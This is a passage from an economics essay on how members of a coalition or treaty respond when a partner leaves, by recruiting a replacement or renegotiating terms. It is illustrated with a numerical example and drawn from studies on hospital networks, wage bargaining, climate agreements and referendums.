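Real candidates differ, and the ones most willing to join may have the least to offer. Suppose each unit of F's effort does half as much good as a unit of anyone else's. The group of five would then ask F for an effort of 2.5 and the others for 5 each. F would get about 19.1 by joining and 17.1 by staying out, so it would join without payment. But the four partners would gain only 2 in total, whereas a candidate as capable as A would bring them 14. They would do better to pay the capable candidate the 4 it needs to join and keep the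 remaining 10.

If F's effort did no good at all, F would be even more eager to join. It would gain 4, because the partners would take its interests into account and work harder. Each partner would lose 0.5. A country with almost no emissions to cut may be happy to join a clean-air treaty for a similar reason.

A capable newcomer may also be less productive at first. If F needs a year to learn A's job and is half as productive until then, the partners gain only 2 in that year. Vetting candidates takes time too, and for every year the seat is empty, the four partners forgo the 14 they would have gained from a full replacement. B may also leave during the search. A stable group has time for a long search, but a group of four like this one may have to choose between searching carefully and keeping B.

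The number of suitable candidates also affects the price. If only F can do what A did, F can ask for nearly 14. If the benefit is excludable and several outsiders could do the job, they will compete for the seat and the price will fall.

Parties are often outside an agreement for a reason. Belleflamme studied firms that join associations to reduce their costs before competing with one another. He shows that an earlier prediction, that all the firms would end up in one association, depends on the firms being identical. When firms differ, two associations can exist side by side, and the members of each like it better than any non-member does. To replace a member, such an association has to recruit from firms that like it less than its remaining members do.

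### Who decides on admission

Any outsider may join under open membership, but under exclusive membership an outsider needs the consent of existing members, perhaps a majority or all of them. In *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Finus and Rundshagen (2003) compared six sets of rules for countries that could differ in any way. They found that agreements were more stable under exclusive membership, and more stable still when more members had to consent, even though open membership might seem better for a treaty that is short of members. They reached the same conclusion for the general class of agreements that benefit outsiders in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (2009).

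Part of the explanation is that external stability is easier to achieve when members can turn outsiders away. In the example, the partners would veto the candidate whose effort did no good, which under open membership would join and leave each of them 0.5 worse off. They would never veto a candidate identical to themselves, because every partner would gain from its arrival, but they have difficulty finding one that wants to join.

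Exclusive membership keeps small groups undisturbed, and in simulations it also leads to better outcomes. *The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes on the Success of International Climate Agreements* compares membership and voting rules in a climate model with twelve world regions. Exclusive membership did better than open membership, and unanimous voting did better than majority voting, for both welfare and the environment.

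Yi (1998) found a similar result in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, for identical firms whose research findings leak to outsiders. Exclusive membership led to more concentrated coalitions and more research. But the most efficient outcome, a coalition of all the firms, rarely formed under either rule, because firms preferred to benefit from research that others paid for. Yi suggests that governments subsidise research consortia to encourage wider membership, so that a third party in effect pays the entry price.

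These results are about how agreements form, and they are weaker support for a consent rule when partners need to fill a seat quickly. If admission must be unanimous, B can refuse to approve F until C, D and E give it something in return.

### Replacement as a threat

Partners can also use the prospect of replacement to limit what a member can demand for staying, before anyone leaves. In *Equilibrium Provider Networks*, Ho and Lee (2019) worked out how this affects the prices an American health insurer negotiates with hospitals. The insurer's network is the set of hospitals its customers can use.

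Economists had usually modelled negotiations between insurers and hospitals using Nash-in-Nash bargaining. The insurer bargains with each hospital separately, and the two divide the gains from their contract, taking every other contract as settled. If the talks fail, the insurer does without that hospital. In Ho and Lee's version, "Nash-in-Nash with Threat of Replacement", the insurer can also replace that hospital with one from outside the network.

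The hospital then gets the lower of two prices: the ordinary bargained price, or the price at which the insurer would be equally happy to replace the hospital with the best available substitute and pay that substitute the least it would accept.

In their example, hospital i is worth 10 to the insurer and hospital k is worth x, which is less than 10. The hospitals have no costs, and the insurer and hospitals have equal bargaining power. Without k, the insurer and hospital i would split the 10 equally, so the price would be 5. But the insurer could switch to k, pay it next to nothing and keep x, so it will not pay i more than 10 − x. The price is therefore min{5, 10 − x}.

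If x is 8, hospital i gets 2. If x is 3, it gets 5, as if k did not exist, because the insurer would rather pay 5 for i than have k for free. With equal bargaining power, a substitute affects the price only if it is worth at least half as much as the current member. If it were worth more than the current member, the insurer would switch. A consortium that pays a member to run a laboratory is in much the same position. A second laboratory that could do only a third of the work would not help it negotiate a lower price.

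For the rule to hold, the insurer must be able to commit to a limited number of hospitals, since otherwise a hospital could expect a contract whatever the others did. The insurer must also be able to return to a hospital after talks break down. If it could not, k would know that i was no longer available and would ask for more than its minimum.

Ho and Lee applied the model to 2004 data from the California agency that manages health benefits for the state's public employees. In June 2004 one of the agency's insurers, Blue Shield, asked the state regulator for permission to drop 38 expensive hospitals from its network. The regulator allowed it to drop 24.

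In a simulation of 12 local markets, Blue Shield would leave out at least one of the major hospital groups in eight of them if it were free to choose its network. Its payments to hospitals would be 11.9 per cent lower on average across the 12 markets than with a network that included all the major groups. In the markets where it left a group out, prices would fall by an average of 18 per cent, and in some by as much as 30 per cent.

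Most of the saving came from the threat of replacement. The average cost of treating Blue Shield's patients hardly changed, so the saving did not come from sending them to more efficient hospitals. When Ho and Lee kept prices at their full-network level, the smaller network cost Blue Shield 0.7 per cent more.

In Sacramento, the effect on prices depended on which hospitals Blue Shield left out. Marshall and Rideout both serve outlying areas. Leaving out Marshall reduced Rideout's price by 18 per cent and had little effect on other hospitals' prices. Leaving out both reduced the other hospitals' prices by less than 4 per cent. When Blue Shield also left out UC Davis, prices at the two largest groups, Sutter and Dignity, fell by about 17 per cent each, because UC Davis is closer to the city centre and Blue Shield could threaten to send their patients there.

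These are simulated prices, and the model was only roughly right about what Blue Shield proposed. It predicted the correct number of excluded groups in three of the 12 markets, too many exclusions in some of the others and too few in the rest. In Sacramento it predicted that Blue Shield would drop three smaller groups, including UC Davis, but Blue Shield proposed to drop Sutter. Ho and Lee suggest that politics may have protected UC Davis, because many of the people insured worked for the state. Ordinary Nash-in-Nash did worse, predicting that Blue Shield would exclude no groups.

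### Where the threat fails

The insurer's threat works because a hospital loses business when it is left out. Ho and Lee assume that a hospital outside the network is unaffected by which others are in it, but this assumption fails for an agreement that benefits outsiders. If B, C, D and E carried out a threat to replace A with F, A's payoff would rise from 13.5 to 25.5.

The partners would also find it hard to commit to excluding A. The insurer can gain by keeping its network small, but in the six-party example each member gets 13.5 in a group of five and 18 in a group of six, so the partners would want to readmit A if it asked to return after F had joined.

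The threat of replacement is more useful in a club with an excludable benefit, but several partners must still agree on whom to admit and who will pay, whereas Blue Shield could decide alone. The member may also be able to join another group. In Ho and Lee's model, only the insurer can switch partners. They justify this by noting that the hospitals already had contracts with one of Blue Shield's two rivals and that the other rival used its own hospitals. They leave open what happens when both sides can replace each other. If two consortia want a firm's laboratory, the firm could use the second consortium's interest to negotiate a higher price from the first, just as the first could use a rival laboratory to negotiate a lower one.

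## Renegotiating a smaller agreement and what the bargaining costs

If the remaining partners cannot find a suitable newcomer, or would have to give up too much to recruit one, they can still change the terms among themselves. After A's exit, B, C, D and E have to decide how much effort each owes and how to divide the group's gains. Their interests mostly align on effort, since the right level makes all four better off, but they conflict on the division because a larger share for one partner leaves less for the others. Talks about effort can easily turn into talks about shares.

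### What new terms are worth

The four partners get 9.5 each at the old effort of 5 and 10 each at an effort of 4, so renegotiating gains them 0.5 each, or 2 in total. The bargaining cost is everything they lose in reaching a deal: staff time, legal fees, delay, concessions to partners who hold out, and secrets they have to disclose. If it is more than the gain, they do better to keep the old terms.

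These payoffs are for one period, say a year, whereas the partners bear most of the bargaining cost once. New terms that last five years are worth 10 before discounting. But the four may not expect to stay together that long, since B gains by leaving.

The gain from renegotiating after one exit is small because the old effort is only one unit from the new best level. When every member's effort is d units from the best level, each loses d²/2, which is 0.5 for one unit and 2 for two. If B also left, and C, D and E kept making an effort of 5, each would get 5.5 instead of the 7.5 they could get at an effort of 3. New terms would then be worth 6 a year to the three of them together. If the terms lasted only a year and the bargaining cost was 3, the partners would keep the old terms after one exit and renegotiate after two.

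But waiting makes the next exit more likely. B gains 1.5 by leaving a group of four that has re-optimised, and 2 by leaving while the old terms stand. If C, D and E would keep to those terms, at an effort of 5, even after B left, B would gain 8.

The outsiders, A and F, would lose more from new terms than the partners would gain. Each would drop from 21.5 to 17.5, a combined loss of 8, so they could afford to pay the partners not to change the agreement.

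In *Optimal coalition splitting with heterogenous strategies*, Boucekkine, Camacho and colleagues model pollution that builds up over time, and compare what happens when the remaining partners keep their old commitments with what happens when they re-optimise. They point out that the remaining members kept their commitments when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the United States left the Paris Agreement and the United Kingdom left the European Union. They call this "utterly surprising" because the members could have done better by re-optimising. In their simulations, long-run pollution is around 80 per cent higher when the remaining partners re-optimise than when they keep their old commitments.

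In Boucekkine and colleagues' model, a leaver whose technology is as good as the other members' does better if they keep the old terms than if they renegotiate. A leaver with better technology does better if they renegotiate, though Boucekkine and colleagues cannot tell how robust this reversal is. In the simulations with equal technology, the leaver also holds at least 82 per cent of the coalition's joint payoff, a share that few members of a real treaty have.

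### Who can ask for more after an exit

An exit can also change what each remaining partner can demand. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, studied this for a firm and its employees. They had set out the wage formula in a working paper, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993). The firm bargains with each worker separately, and either side can reopen the wage at any time before production starts. A worker who leaves cannot be replaced in time because training takes too long, so each exit reopens the firm's bargain with everyone who stays.

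Suppose one worker produces 6, two together produce 10, and neither worker could earn anything elsewhere. In each negotiation, the firm and the worker split equally what they would lose if the worker left. With one worker, they split the 6, so the wage is 3.

If one of two workers leaves, the firm loses 4 units of output and has to raise the other worker's wage to 3. If both now earn w, the firm saves w on the worker who leaves and pays the other 3 − w more, so its total loss is 4 − w + (3 − w) = 7 − 2w. The worker who leaves loses w. Setting the two losses equal gives w = 7/3. If the firm knew the other wage would stay fixed, each worker would get only 2.

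When one of the two workers leaves, the other's wage rises from 7/3 to 3. The firm no longer has a second worker to fall back on, so it depends more on the one who stays. A suitable outsider who could start at once would limit the raise, because the firm could threaten to replace the remaining worker.

The worker who stays gains only because the two partly did the same job. If one worker alone produced 2 and the pair still produced 10, each would earn 3 while both were there, and the one who stayed would earn 1 after the other left. A partner that can do some of the leaver's work, such as a laboratory that duplicates its tests, is in a stronger position after the exit and can ask for more. A partner whose contribution is worth little without the leaver's, such as a laboratory that analysed its data, is in a weaker position and may have to accept less.

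Stole and Zwiebel show that a firm in this position hires more workers than it otherwise would, to keep wages down. In the example, a third worker who adds nothing to output lowers everyone's wage to 7/6 and raises the firm's profit from 5.33 to 6.5. A consortium that pays its members individually could likewise benefit from a partner it hardly needs, if that partner joins before anyone leaves.

Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found a mistake in this theory. In Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining game, the firm meets the workers in a fixed order, and a breakdown with any of them cancels all the earlier deals. This game favours workers who bargain early, rather than leading to equal wages as Stole and Zwiebel claimed. An extra dollar for the first worker leaves a dollar less for the firm and the second worker to split, so each of them loses 50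 cents. Because the firm loses only 50 cents of each extra dollar, it gives way more easily to the first worker. In the example, the first worker gets 3.5 and the second gets 1.75.

Brügemann and colleagues restore equal wages by changing the procedure. In their "Rolodex Game", a worker who turns down the firm's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue, so nobody benefits from being early. The wage of 7/3 is therefore defensible, but it depends on how the parties negotiate. If the remaining partners negotiate one at a time, the order will probably matter.

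The firm in these models owns the equipment, and the workers bargain only with the firm. Most treaties and governing coalitions have no such owner, and their members can leave in groups. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends standard bargaining theory to cover this. In its solution, each party first receives what it would get alone if the talks failed, and the parties then divide the rest, so a better individual fallback raises a party's share even if it never uses it. A group's threat to leave has an effect only if every member would gain by carrying it out.

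A member's exit can make such a threat credible. Suppose that A, B, C and D can get 20 together, B, C and D can get 12 without A, B and C can get 9 on their own, and no other group can get anything. If all four share equally, each gets 5, so B and C have no reason to leave for 4.5 each. If A leaves, equal shares of the remaining 12 are only 4 each, so B and C would both gain by leaving too.

Vohra and Ray's solution gives either B or C 4.5 and the remaining two partners 3.75 each. Paying one of them is enough because the other then has nobody to leave with. If B gets the 4.5, C could offer it more than half of the 9 to leave, but B would not believe the offer, since Vohra and Ray assume that a breakaway group divides its gains by the same rule as everyone else. The theory does not determine whether the partners should pay B or C.

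In the six-party example, even a single partner can threaten to leave. The four have 40 between them but would need 46 to match what each could get outside, so redividing the gains would not be enough to hold them together. The same is true of the group of five.

### What the talks cost

For every year of talks, the four partners forgo the 2 they would have gained from new terms, and A gets another year at 21.5 instead of 17.5. If A still has a vote during its notice period, it has a reason to prolong the talks.

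Delay also affects how the partners divide the gain. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection delays agreement by a round. If both value a payoff next round at nine tenths of the same payoff now, the one that makes the first offer gets about 53 per cent. If one of them values next round's payoff at only eight tenths, the more patient party gets about 71 per cent if it makes the first offer and 64 per cent if the other party does. A partner with an election coming or a loan to repay will therefore tend to settle for less.

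In Rubinstein's model, both parties can work out where the offers would lead, so they agree at once. To explain talks that drag on or fail, economists usually assume that one party knows something the others do not.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that cutting its effort would force E to break contracts with suppliers, at a loss of 1, and only E knows whether it has such contracts. The other three members would gain 1.5 together from the new terms. If they offer E nothing extra, it signs only if it has no such contracts, so their expected gain is 1.125. If they offer it 0.5, it signs either way, but they keep only 1. They therefore do better to offer nothing, even though one time in four the group misses a deal that would have made it better off by 1.

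E could show its partners its contracts, but they may also be its competitors, and they would learn what it pays. It could also refuse to sign for a while. Refusing costs E nothing if it has the contracts and 0.5 a year if it does not, so a long refusal is some evidence that its losses are real. The delay hurts the group, but it may be E's cheapest way to prove those losses.

If all four must agree, E can hold out even if it has no hidden losses, because the others would be better off paying it anything up to 1.5 than keeping the old terms. Each partner can do the same, and if all four demand the whole gain of 2, their demands total 8. A rule that lets B, C and D amend the agreement without E helps little if they still owe E an effort of 5, since they cannot clean the air for E alone.

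In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, Kováč and Schmidt (2019) give every member of a climate coalition a veto. They note that a good agreement can then go unsigned even without haggling, because a country that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. They assume that countries in direct talks will avoid this mistake, which is reasonable when the countries are identical and want the same text. The risk of failure is greater in larger groups. If each partner has a nine-in-ten chance of signing, independently of the rest, four partners will all sign about 66 per cent of the time and ten partners about 35 per cent.

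The worker who settled first did best in the wage game, but a coalition partner can gain by signing last. The two cases differ in what happens to the earlier deals if a later negotiation fails. In the wage game, a breakdown cancels them all. If B, C and D have made concessions that stand whatever E does, E has more to gain by waiting.

When one partner wins a concession, the others also learn how much they could gain by refusing to sign. Suppose E demands 1 for its signature, and B, C and D each pay a third of it. Each still gains about 0.17 from the new terms after paying, so they should pay if E is the last to ask. But if D copies E at the next renegotiation, B will have to pay another third. Ignoring discounting, B should turn E down if it thinks D is more likely than not to follow. The partners can reduce this risk by tying the payment to something only E has, such as those supply contracts,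 so that D cannot make the same claim.

### Threats that the partners would take back

A threat to dissolve the agreement does not deter A because the partners would rather not carry it out once A has left. A milder threat fails for the same reason. If the four partners cut their effort to 3, A would get 13.5 outside, the same as it gets as a member, and if they cut it further, A would be worse off for leaving. But each of the four would get 9.5 at an effort of 3 and 10 at an effort of 4, so they would go back up to 4.

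Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test for such threats in 1989. A plan for a long relationship fails if events could lead to a point where all the parties would rather switch to what the plan prescribes for different circumstances. A plan that passes is called renegotiation-proof. It can still include punishments, but at least one party must have a reason to go ahead with them.

Coalition partners can easily punish a current member. If B breaks a promise, C, D and E can take part of its share of the gains, and because they benefit from the punishment, they won't agree to waive it. A party that has left has no share to take, so unless the others can shut it out of something it values, they have to punish it by producing less of what they want themselves.

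Miller and Watson (2025), in the preliminary paper *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, apply a similar test to a coalition that wants to influence outsiders. They find that the coalition's threats and promises to outsiders cannot extend beyond its next renegotiation, because the members will then choose what suits them from that point on, and the outsiders take no part in that decision. Outsiders can therefore ignore any punishment planned for later if the members renegotiate every period, but the threats are more effective when the members renegotiate less often.

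The members can still pay outsiders for what they do within the period. In the six-party example, the four partners could pay A 8 to raise its effort from 1 to 5. The extra effort would be worth 16 to them, so each would end up with 12 instead of 10. A would still have 17.5, so it would be no worse off for having left. In Miller and Watson's model, outsiders even make a greater effort than members in return for direct payments.

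The test also limits how many countries can punish a cheat. In a simpler game from Kováč and Schmidt, each country either cuts its emissions or does not. If each cut is worth 1 to every country and costs the country that makes it 3, then k cooperating countries get k − 3 each. A country that cheats must make amends by cutting its emissions for a period while all the others stop. The others then get 1 each, so they will go through with this only if k − 3 is no more than 1. With more than four members, they would all rather forgive the cheat and keep cooperating.

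Kováč and Schmidt cite Barrett's 1994 paper for the point that even extremely patient countries may be unable to sustain full cooperation if their threats must be renegotiation-proof. In 1999, Barrett again found a limit on how many countries can cooperate. Asheim and colleagues argued in 2006 that two regional treaties can hold more countries than a single global one, since the limit applies to each treaty separately. The limit is less strict if only some members stop cooperating as punishment, because those members gain from stopping and will not want to call the punishment off.

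### When delay holds a large agreement together

Kováč and Schmidt reach a much more hopeful conclusion with the same simple game. In their version, countries negotiate an agreement that permanently binds its signatories. If the negotiating countries decide not to sign, nobody cuts emissions that year and they try again the next.

Suppose six countries would each get 3 a year if they all signed an agreement. If one stays out and the other five sign, the five get 2 each and the outsider gets 5. With only one chance to negotiate, the outsider could rely on the five to sign without it. More countries would then stay out for the same reason, until only three signed and just broke even.

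If the five can negotiate again next year, they may prefer to wait. Signing now gives each of them 2 a year permanently, while waiting gives them nothing this year and 3 a year afterwards if the missing country then joins. If a payoff is worth three quarters as much to them for each year it is delayed, signing now is worth 8 to each of them and waiting is worth 9, so they wait. The country that stayed out loses a year's payoff and then gets the same 3 a year it could have had from the start, so it has no reason to stay out.

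An agreement of k countries can form if k is at least c/b and less than c/b + 1/(1 − δ), where c is the cost of a cut, b is its benefit to each country and δ is the weight each country puts on next year's payoff. More patient countries, those with a higher δ, can form larger agreements.

The five want to carry out this threat, unlike a threat to dissolve the agreement for good. The threat works only if they expect the sixth country to join next year. If they thought it would stay out whatever they did, they would sign at once, and the outsider would get its 5 a year. Kováč and Schmidt describe these expectations as self-fulfilling, and the same model is consistent with agreements of three, four or five countries.

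The model is about countries signing for the first time and, for simplicity, doesn't let them leave afterwards. It can be applied to an exit if the exit ends the agreement and the partners have to start again. In the six-party example, suppose one member leaves the full agreement. The other five can sign a smaller agreement and get 13.5 a year, or carry on without one at 5.5 a year until the leaver comes back and they all get 18. If they value next year's payoff at nine tenths of this year's, they will prefer to wait for up to four years. The leaver would also get 5.5 a year during the wait, instead of the 18 it would have got by staying.

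If the partners expect the talks to take five years, they will sign the smaller agreement and the leaver will get 25.5. To deter withdrawal, delay therefore has to hurt the leaver without lasting so long that the partners settle for the smaller agreement. The leaver must also have to return on its old terms. If it could return with a better share, as the firm in Heitzig's cartel did, it might gain from withdrawing despite a short delay.

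Kováč and Schmidt find that letting countries sign short-term agreements while they wait for a permanent one can increase participation in the permanent agreement. But they warn that the results are sensitive to how the interim talks work, and they suspect the same is true of real negotiations.

### Sharing rules that cost too much to reopen

High bargaining costs can also cause a member to leave. In *Why and when coalitions split* (2022), Boucekkine and colleagues study a coalition that fixes each member's share of the joint payoff at the outset and assume that renegotiating the shares is impossible or too costly. No election or other shock occurs, and the members initially act as if the coalition will last forever. Even so, one of them may find it best to leave after a certain time.

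In the model in Boucekkine and colleagues' *How do coalitions break down* (2023), the member that leaves in this way has a large share of the joint payoff, even though it seems to have the most to lose. The joint payoff shrinks as pollution builds up, and can eventually turn negative. Because a fixed share applies to losses as well as gains, a member that took most of the early benefit would also have to take most of the later harm. Boucekkine and colleagues write that keeping to the rules can become "unbearable". Rennes School of Business' summary of this work, *How Do Coalitions Break Down*, adds that when pollution does little damage, a member leaves sooner the more productive it is compared with the others.

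The partners might keep such a member in by agreeing on a better share for it. In the six-party example, A gains 4 by leaving the group of five, and the other four lose 14 if they re-optimise. A new division that kept A in could make all five better off, as long as the bargaining cost was below 10 and B did not ask for the same treatment.

These findings seem to conflict, since costly bargaining drives members out in one model and keeps them in another. They fit together once it is clear which terms apply while the partners have no deal. A high bargaining cost tends to preserve those terms, and they may be good or bad for a member that leaves:

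| Terms if the four partners cannot agree | Each partner's payoff | A's payoff outside | Gain to the four from moving to an effort of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old effort of 5 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 2 |
| An effort of 3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 2 |
| No agreement | 5.5 | 5.5 | 18 |

Suppose that new terms would last a year and that reaching them costs 3. If A's exit leaves the other four at an effort of 5, they will stay there, and A gains 8 by leaving. If the agreement had instead set their effort after an exit at 3, the same cost would keep them at 3, and A would gain nothing by leaving. That threat failed the renegotiation-proofness test, but it would now be credible because renegotiating would cost the four more than they would gain from it.

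If an exit leaves the remaining partners with no agreement, a bargaining cost of 3 is far too small to stop them from making a new one. In Kováč and Schmidt's model, partners in that position hold out because they expect the missing country to return. In Boucekkine and colleagues' model, the costs keep the original shares in place while everyone is still a member, so a member that can no longer accept its share can only leave.

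Karp and Sakamoto note that a cost of reopening talks would make countries less willing to abandon both large and small agreements, so its overall effect is uncertain. The effect is less uncertain for an existing treaty, because the old obligations usually continue after an exit, which puts the remaining partners in the first row of the table. In that case, a high bargaining cost is likely to help the country that leaves.

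## Choosing between replacement and renegotiation

B, C, D and E can now compare their options in the same units. If they keep the old terms, they get 9.5 each, or 38 together. If they agree on new terms at an effort of 4, they get 10 each, or 40 together, less the bargaining cost t. If F takes A's place, they get 13.5 each, or 54 together, less F's entry price of 4 and the cost h of finding, vetting and training F.

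| Option | Total for the four partners | Total if t = 1 and h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 38 | 38 |
| Renegotiate | 40 − t | 39 |
| Replace A with F | 50 − h | 46 |

Replacing A is better than carrying on if h is below 12, and better than renegotiating if h is below 10 + t. The partners should replace A only if both conditions hold. Otherwise, they should renegotiate if t is below 2 and carry on if t is above 2.

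The limit of 12 is too high when talks are expensive (t above 2). F asks for 4 because it would get 17.5 outside a group of four that had cut its effort. If t is above 2, the four will not cut their effort, and F will get 21.5 by staying out. It will want 8 to join, so the partners should replace A only if h is below 8. Expensive talks therefore also raise the cost of a replacement, even though F takes no part in them.

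### Searching before settling

The partners may not know whether they will find anyone suitable. If they spend the 4 on a search and renegotiate, at a cost of 1, only if it fails, they end up with 46 after a successful search and 39 − 4 = 35 after a failed one, compared with 39 if they renegotiate at once. If s is the chance of success, searching first is better when 46s + 35(1 − s) is more than 39, that is, when s exceeds 4/11, or about 36 per cent. For other values of the search cost h and the renegotiation cost t, the threshold is h/(10 + t), as long as t is below 2.

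This calculation assumes that F still asks for only 4 at the end of the search. By then the partners have spent their recruiting budget, and they would pay F up to 15 rather than fall back on 39. If they and F settle on the midpoint between 4 and 15, F gets 9.5 and the partners keep 40.5 after recruiting costs. Searching first is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 8/11, twice the earlier threshold. The partners should therefore agree on a price with a candidate before they spend much on vetting it.

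They can also sign a smaller interim agreement and leave the fifth seat open, as the eleven Pacific countries did when they froze provisions they could later reinstate. If the search takes a year, interim terms at an effort of 4 bring in 2, and negotiating them takes away 1. The partners will already have the terms they need if the search fails. If it succeeds, they will want to return to an effort of 5, but a second round of talks would use up the remaining gain. They can avoid those talks by writing into the interim text that effort returns to 5 when a fifth member joins.

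Interim terms also give F less reason to delay. F gets 21.5 a year for doing nothing while the partners search on the old terms, compared with 17.5 under the smaller agreement. The main risk is that E will ask for a larger share before it signs and treat that share as its starting point when F arrives.

### Changing the example's assumptions

These thresholds all come from an example with identical parties, a single period and payoffs that everyone knows. The single-period assumption matters most. Talks and recruiting are one-off costs, so a long-lived agreement can justify a search that would not be worthwhile for a project with a year to run. Over five years, without discounting, renegotiating is worth 200 − t and replacing A is worth 250 − h, even if F collects its 4 every year. With the same costs as before, searching first is then the better choice if the chance of success is above 4/51,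 or about 8 per cent.

Differences between candidates can reverse the choice. The candidate whose effort did half as much good as anyone else's would join without payment but would raise the four partners' total only from 40 to 42. After a recruiting cost of 4, the partners would have 38, less than the 39 they could get by renegotiating.

The partners are also unlikely to know their payoffs to within a point or two. In the first table, replacement leads by 7, so it would still lead despite moderate errors. Renegotiating leads carrying on by only 1, which a slightly longer negotiation would erase. A group that cannot estimate its bargaining cost that precisely has little reason to open talks after a single exit, unless it expects the new terms to last.

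### How a good response encourages exit

The analysis so far assumes that A has already left, but A's decision to leave also depends on how it expects its partners to respond. The response that is best for them may also be best for A. If F replaces A, A gets 25.5. Suppose that without a replacement B would also leave and the agreement would shrink to three members, giving A 11.5. If A expects a replacement with probability r, its expected payoff from leaving is 25.5r + 11.5(1 − r). A gets 13.5 as a member, so it does at least as well by staying only if r is at most 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

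What A expects if the search fails matters just as much:

| If nobody replaces A | A's payoff in that case | Highest chance of replacement at which A stays |
|---|---|---|
| The four carry on | 21.5 | None; A leaves anyway |
| The four re-optimise | 17.5 | None; A leaves anyway |
| B leaves too, three remain | 11.5 | 1/7 |
| The agreement dissolves | 5.5 | 2/5 |

In the third row, the partners have a strong reason to search. If they do not search, B ends up with 11.5 and C, D and E with 7.5 each, for a total of 34, or 33 after the three who remain spend 1 on new terms. If they find F in time, F will join without payment, because it would also get only 11.5 otherwise, and the four will have 54 − 4 = 50. A failed search leaves them with 29. Searching is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 4/21, or about 19 per cent.

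A leaves once the search for a replacement has more than a 14 per cent chance of success. With these costs, any search worth making after A leaves is therefore likely enough to succeed that A gains by leaving. A search can be worth making without giving A a reason to leave only if recruiting costs less than 3. For example, a search costing 2 is worth making at a 12 per cent chance of success, which is too low to make A leave.

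If the chance of success is one half, the four partners can expect 39.5 from searching and 33 from doing nothing, so they search. A expects 18.5 from leaving, so it leaves. If A had believed that the partners would not look for a replacement, it would have stayed and they would have kept their 54. A believable promise not to search would therefore have been worth 14.5 to them, the difference between 54 and 39.5.

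A has no reason to believe such a promise. Once A has left, C, D and E each face a drop to about 7, and they would do better to pay for the whole search themselves, even if B contributed nothing. The promise fails in the same way as the threat to dissolve the agreement. Miller and Watson calculate what a coalition could achieve if it negotiated only once, at the start, and so could hold every outsider to the lowest payoff that any equilibrium allows. But A can expect this coalition to meet again, and it can reconsider when it does.

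A would believe the promise if nobody else could do A's work. An irreplaceable member may be able to demand more while it stays, but in this example it has less to gain by leaving than a member that F could replace.

The order in which the partners offer the seat can also help. Suppose that B will leave unless somebody joins, and that the partners ask F first and A, the member that left, last. F declines because it expects A to accept, which would give F 25.5. A then accepts because it gets 13.5 by returning and 11.5 otherwise, so it ends up no better off than before it left. If the partners ask A first, A declines, F accepts, and A gets 25.5. The partners get 13.5 each either way, before recruiting costs, so they would have no reason to break a promise to ask A last. But this works only if A is free to return and B would leave before the partners could ask F again.

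In *The Accommodation Dilemma* (2021), the political scientist Stefanie Walter describes a similar conflict in international organisations, which arises when a country's voters have backed leaving an agreement or changing its terms. The other members can make concessions, which saves much of the cooperation but may encourage other countries to try the same thing. They can also refuse and hope the country backs down, but if it does not, they lose many of the benefits too. They therefore have reason to stand firm at first and compromise if that fails, and a well-informed leaver will expect this.

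Walter predicts that the remaining partners will make concessions when they have much to lose and other members are unlikely to follow, and will refuse when the opposite holds. She finds that these predictions largely fit what happened after seven referendums. This is modest support, since there were few cases and she rated the risks after the outcomes were known. Partners who want to respond generously without inviting more exits can still learn from Greenland, which received terms that few other members could have claimed. When it left the European Communities in 1985, the other members gave it a status that already existed for former colonies and a special fisheries arrangement, and stated in the treaty that it was a special case.

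### When outsiders can be shut out

The conflict depends on the leaver continuing to benefit. A firm that pays 7 a year for a database worth 10 loses 3 a year by leaving, whether or not another firm takes its place, so the club can replace it without making exit more attractive to anyone else. Quick replacement may even discourage exits, because a firm that left hoping to be offered a lower fee to return would find its place taken.

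Partners can deter withdrawal by excluding outsiders from only part of the benefit of the members' effort. Suppose A is certain that F will replace it. The five members make 25 units of effort, and A gains another 0.5 from its own effort after costs. If 52 per cent of the members' benefit reaches A, it gets 13 + 0.5 = 13.5, the same as it had as a member. The partners could replace A every time without giving it a reason to leave if they withheld slightly more than 48 per cent.

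Coalition partners can withhold benefits from a member that leaves by tying several agreements together. In 2014, Swiss voters backed immigration quotas that conflicted with Switzerland's free movement treaty with the European Union. That treaty was legally tied to others on subjects from research to traffic, so Switzerland risked losing much more than free movement. According to Walter, the EU refused to negotiate and Switzerland did not implement the quotas. Refusing was also risky for the EU, because Switzerland was its third-largest trading partner. Excluding a leaver harms both sides when they trade heavily, whereas the members of a database club lose little by it.

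### Signs that the choice is going wrong

Partners who renegotiate can lose from it if one demand leads to another. In the example, the first round of talks raises their total for the year from 38 to 39. A second round, also costing 1, takes it back to 38, and a third leaves them worse off than under the old terms. Concessions to a weak partner are especially likely to bring more demands. Walter argues that when a country with little bargaining power wins a concession, most other members will conclude that they could get one too.

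However, a second demand is sometimes legitimate. After an Icelandic bank failed, Britain and the Netherlands claimed up to 4.5 billion euros from Iceland to cover their savers' deposits. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in 2010. The two governments offered better terms, which voters rejected in 2011. The dispute then went to court, where Iceland won in 2013. Partners who receive a second demand should therefore check its merits before treating it as a tactic.

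Partners that choose replacement should compare what the newcomer contributes with what it promised. If F makes an effort of x instead of 5, the four partners together get 34 + 4x, minus the 4 they pay F. If x is below 2.25, they would do better to stop paying F and renegotiate. A newcomer may fall short at first because it is still learning, but in that case its contribution should rise.

F also has a strong reason to fall short. If it collects its 4 and makes an effort of only 1, it gets 25.5 instead of 17.5. The entry price of 4 is therefore enough only if F can be held to its promise for as long as it is a member. Otherwise, the partners have to pay it 8, and only after it has done the work. Replacement would then be worth 42 after recruiting costs of 4, still more than the 39 from renegotiating. Coalition models often leave this problem out. Heitzig acknowledges that his model covers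 exit but not a member that stays and breaks the agreement.

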